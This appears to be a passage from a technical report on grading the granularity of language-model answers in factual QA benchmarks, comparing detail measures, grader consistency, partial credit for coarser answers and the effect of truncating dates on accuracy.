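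Word count did better than Granuscore on Ellinger and Groh's pairs. The table gives agreement with the final labels on the 162 pairs that people could order. A grader that always answered "equally fine" would match the labels on 49% of them, with a κ of 0.

| Measure | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58.0% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64.2% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 69.8% | 0.48 |
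| GPT-6 Luna | 75.3% | 0.57 |

The reversal likely has several causes. The GRANOLA-EQ test leaves out ties, which make up half of these pairs. It also uses bare phrases, where the finest answer is often a short name ("Elmer Rice") and a coarser one is a longer description ("an American playwright"). In whole sentences, extra words more often add detail. Averaging over noun phrases can also mislead, since adding "China" to the name of a Chinese town probably makes the answer score as coarser, although it removes no detail.

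Word count is also flawed, because it treats additional information as finer detail. Ellinger and colleagues distinguish the two. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" gives more information than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it describes the skateboarder and the competition no more specifically. The record is a separate fact, like Empress Eugénie's presence at the canal.

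Combining the two measures helps, but the combination still has trouble with the canal example. It puts both measures on a common scale, gives word count a weight of 0.7 and Granuscore 0.3, and treats small differences as ties. "The canal opened in the 1860s" is one word longer than "The canal opened in 1869", so by the published weights it counts as coarser only if its Granuscore is at least 18 points higher, a bigger step than from San Diego to California. GRANOLA-EQ has no questions with dates as answers, so there is little reason to expect a Granuscore difference that large.

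The choice of measure matters more for some uses than for others. Ellinger and Groh asked how often a trained model's answer was preferable to the original one, ranking answers first by correctness and then by detail. For Ministral 3 3B, the trained answer won 31.8% of the time using Luna and 31.7% using the combined measure. The figures are close because detail matters only when both answers are correct, which is rare.

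The trained models also appeared to give coarser answers when the original model had been less confident, but the estimated size of this effect depended heavily on the measure. On GRANOLA-EQ, the odds that Qwen3.5-9B's trained answer was coarser were 11.3 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence when measured with Luna, but only 3.7 times as high with the combined measure. For the smallest model on SimpleQA, the figures were 1.3 with Luna and 3.3 with the combined measure. The effect was in the same direction under both measures for every model and benchmark, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

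A general-purpose similarity score is even less useful. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, on answers from Google's PaLM 2, comparing each answer only with the most specific key. Answers that matched this key averaged 0.83, correct but coarser answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26. No cut-off could reliably accept a coarser correct answer such as "in the 1860s" and reject a wrong one such as "1871". The last two averages may be close partly because the researchers identified coarser correct answers by shared words, which may have let in some wrong ones. But the entailment model discussed under two-way entailment also gave low scores to correct answers that differed in length.

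### Grades that change from run to run

A grader can also mark the same answer differently the second time. Feng and colleagues ran four language-model graders twice on up to 427 answers. Verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" were fairly stable. "Cannot judge" and the in-between verdicts this report deals with, such as "coarser" and "partial", were the least repeatable.

A grader's choice between neighbouring verdicts matters more when their scores are further apart. On AA-Omniscience's index, an answer gains a whole point if the grader switches from "partially correct" to "correct". Feng and colleagues gave easily confused verdicts similar scores in their grader, FactForm. If its evidence is inconclusive, an answer less specific than the key gets 0.85 before later adjustments, and an answer that matches the key gets 1.

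Repeated grading can also help find problems. When Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times, they found four recurring patterns among the unstable grades, at least two of which involve the level of detail. In one, the model gave an approximate number, answering that an astronomer could classify 180 stars per hour when the key was 200. In another, the question was how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The key was 7, and the model replied that the series gives no exact number but that he had been there "for a very long time". That reply is consistent with seven years but much less specific than the key, and the grades varied on whether it counted as an attempt.

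The exercise doesn't show how common such cases are, and the high randomness setting made the grades vary more than they would in normal use. Repeated grading also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. Feng and colleagues split a grader's error into a systematic part, the average error over many runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging R independent runs divides the typical fluctuation by √R, so ten runs reduce it by a factor of about 3.2, but the systematic part stays the same. If a grader always rejects "in the 1860s" where people would accept it, all ten grades will match and the answer won't come up for review.

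### How often detail causes a disagreement

Yona and colleagues write that differences in granularity account for roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between string matching and human graders, citing two studies. The first, by Kamalloo and colleagues, attributes 15.0% of exact match's wrongful rejections to granularity, as mentioned in the first section. That figure supports only the top of the range.

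The second is *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023), which sorts ChatGPT's failures into four kinds (comprehension, factuality, specificity and inference) and finds that factuality contributes most. If the 10% comes from this paper, it is a share of ChatGPT's failures rather than of the disagreements between string matching and people, so the two figures measure different things and shouldn't form a range.

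The 15.0% is a share of the 493 good answers that exact match rejected. It amounts to about 74 answers, or 5% of the 1,490 that Kamalloo and colleagues examined. Human marking raised the twelve systems' accuracy by 24 points on average, so if differences in detail caused 15% of that rise, they accounted for between 3 and 4 points. Few researchers would now use exact match to grade answers in a model's own words. When Kamalloo and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader instead, it rejected only 137 good answers, and most differences in detail no longer led to a rejection.

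### Accepting coarser answers

Yona and colleagues measured the effect of the rule more directly in their experiments with GRANOLA-EQ, though on PaLM 2, which is now several generations old. They marked the same answers twice, once against the most specific key and once against the whole list of keys. Accepting the less specific keys added about 5 points to accuracy with ordinary decoding, where the model picks the most likely word at each step, and nearly 20 points with DRAG, which merges several sampled answers into one.

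DRAG gains more because it produces more coarse answers. The table shows approximate results for the medium-sized PaLM 2. The share of answers at the finest level is 100% minus the other three shares.

| Result | Ordinary decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the finest level | 45% | 37% |
| Correct but coarser | 5% | 20% |
| Abstention | 0% | 7% |
| Wrong | 50% | 36% |

The marking rule determines which method scores higher. Ordinary decoding scores 45% and DRAG 37% if only the finest answer counts, but DRAG leads by 57% to 50% if any true answer on the list counts. Leaving out abstentions, as Yona and colleagues do when they calculate accuracy, raises DRAG's scores to about 40% and 61% but doesn't change which method scores higher under either rule. If every coarser answer earned the same partial credit and abstentions earned nothing, DRAG would score higher once that credit exceeded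 about half a mark.

Yona and colleagues also grouped the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. With DRAG, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply for obscure subjects, but accuracy on the whole list levelled off. They conclude that models know something about even very rare subjects, only less precisely. They may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the guessing from names discussed in the previous section, which works as well for obscure people as for famous ones and could produce the same pattern.

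### Cutting dates back to the year

The largest effects come from a 2026 experiment by Ellinger and Groh, which used their questions about the births and deaths of well-known people. After the models had answered, a program replaced any answer more specific than a chosen level with its equivalent at that level, so that "17 March 1869" became "1869", and left the other answers unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of four models before and after the replacement.

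| Model | Dates, as given | Dates, shortened | Places, as given | Places, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.84% | 87.11% (century) | 31.10% | 58.66% (country) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.36% | 74.53% (year) | 44.09% | 63.78% (country) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.01% | 83.96% (year) | 40.16% | 61.02% (country) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.00% | 83.33% (year) | 59.45% | 59.45% (city) |

These gains are much larger than the 5 points from GRANOLA-EQ, although the scoring rule already accepted coarser answers before the program shortened anything. Accepting "1869" when the key is a full date doesn't help a model that answers "17 March 1869" and gets the year right but not the full date. To give that model credit for the year, a grader has to ignore the false part of its answer. Because models usually give full dates, ignoring the false part raises scores far more than accepting coarser answers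 does.

How specific the answers are also affects comparisons between models. With the answers as given, Qwen3.5-9B leads Gemma 4 31B by 11 points on dates. When both answer only with the year, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. The two models get the year right about equally often, so most of the original gap comes from the days and months they add.

Some of the answers that the program made correct by shortening them did not contain a false day. Ellinger and Groh's rule marks answers finer than the key as wrong, so a true full date counts as wrong if Wikidata records only the year, and shortening it to the year makes it correct. The gains therefore come from removing both false detail and detail that the key is too coarse to confirm. For people from recent centuries, whose exact dates are usually on record, most of the removed detail is presumably false.

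The researchers chose the level of detail for each model and type of question after seeing the test results, to maximise their utility score, which rewards more specific answers and penalises errors. A developer who had to choose in advance might do a little worse. Accuracy would not have helped in choosing the level, because it is always highest at the coarsest one. This is why the smallest model has the highest accuracy in the table when its answers are shortened to the century.

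The same problem affects the comparison with training. For all four models, shortened answers were more accurate on dates than the trained models' answers. Training scored higher on utility for the three smaller models, for example by 29.6 to 15.0 (multiplied by 100) for Ministral. But after allowing for the choice of test questions, only Ministral's advantage on dates was clear. For Gemma, shortening scored clearly higher than training, by 29.9 to 15.5.

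### When the question fixes the precision

The rule matters less on SimpleQA, whose questions specify whether the answer should be a year or a date. In the human recheck of 1,000 questions by Wei and colleagues, the automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong, 15 of them mistakenly. Of the 41 genuine errors, seven (17%) were incomplete answers, six contradicted the source that the person answering had cited, and 28 revealed faults in the questions or keys. The incomplete answers made up only 0.7% of all answers. They were probably oversights, so they are weak evidence of how often an unsure model would give only the decade.

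Wei and colleagues also read 300 graded responses from models, 100 for each grade, and reassuringly disagreed with only two of the grades. On the human answers, the grader's fifteen mistakes amounted to wrongly rejecting about 1.6% of the good ones. At that rate, its mistakes are hard to notice for a model that gets most questions wrong, but they make up a quarter of the rejected answers for someone who is nearly always right. So if the rate stays the same as models improve, wrong rejections will make up a larger share of the answers the grader rejects.

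Replacing exact numbers with ranges in SimpleQA Verified, as described earlier, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The overall rise is small, but the new rule affected few questions. Haas and colleagues gave a margin of error to 96 of the 201 numeric keys they sorted, and most of the rest had to match exactly. A rise of 1.9 points on 1,073 questions is about 20 answers, so the rule may have changed the grade of roughly one in five answers it applied to.

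Changing the set of questions affected the score by a similar amount. Removing questions with conflicting non-numeric sources had raised the same model's score from 54.0 to 56.1, and removing questions that all the leading models answered correctly later lowered it from 58.4 to 55.6. A two-point difference between published scores may therefore reflect the marking rule, the choice of questions or the models. The experiment with ranges can isolate the rule's effect because the questions stayed the same, but Haas and colleagues report it for only one model.

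### Higher accuracy without more information

Accuracy can rise because a model says less. In Ellinger and Groh's comparison, described in the previous section, empty answers such as "was written by an author" won more often than they lost against every model. The comparison favours empty answers because the researchers counted them as correct by definition, so each one beat every wrong answer and every abstention. Counting how many of a model's correct answers said more than the empty one is more informative.

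| Model | Correct, before training | Correct, after training | Correct and finer than the empty answer, before | Correct and finer than the empty answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% | 36.3% | 11.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% | 52.8% | 20.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% | 36.2% | 25.2% | 31.8% |

Before training, nearly every correct answer was informative, meaning more specific than an empty answer such as "an author" or "someone". After training, Qwen's accuracy was 32.5 points higher, but the share of its answers that were both correct and informative rose by only 12.5 points. Its answer was correct but uninformative in 19% of all comparisons. Qwen is far more accurate than the other three trained models, but all four are within three points of each other on the share of informative correct answers, with Ministral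 slightly ahead.

These figures depend on how Luna graded both correctness and detail. Its correctness grades agreed well with a human annotator's on 96 answers (κ = 0.87), but only one person did the labelling. The annotator also looked up 12 of the study's 136 answers on the web and changed the labels of eight. Some of those eight may be true but coarse answers that were missing from the keys. If so, even a list of several keys doesn't cover every acceptable level of detail.
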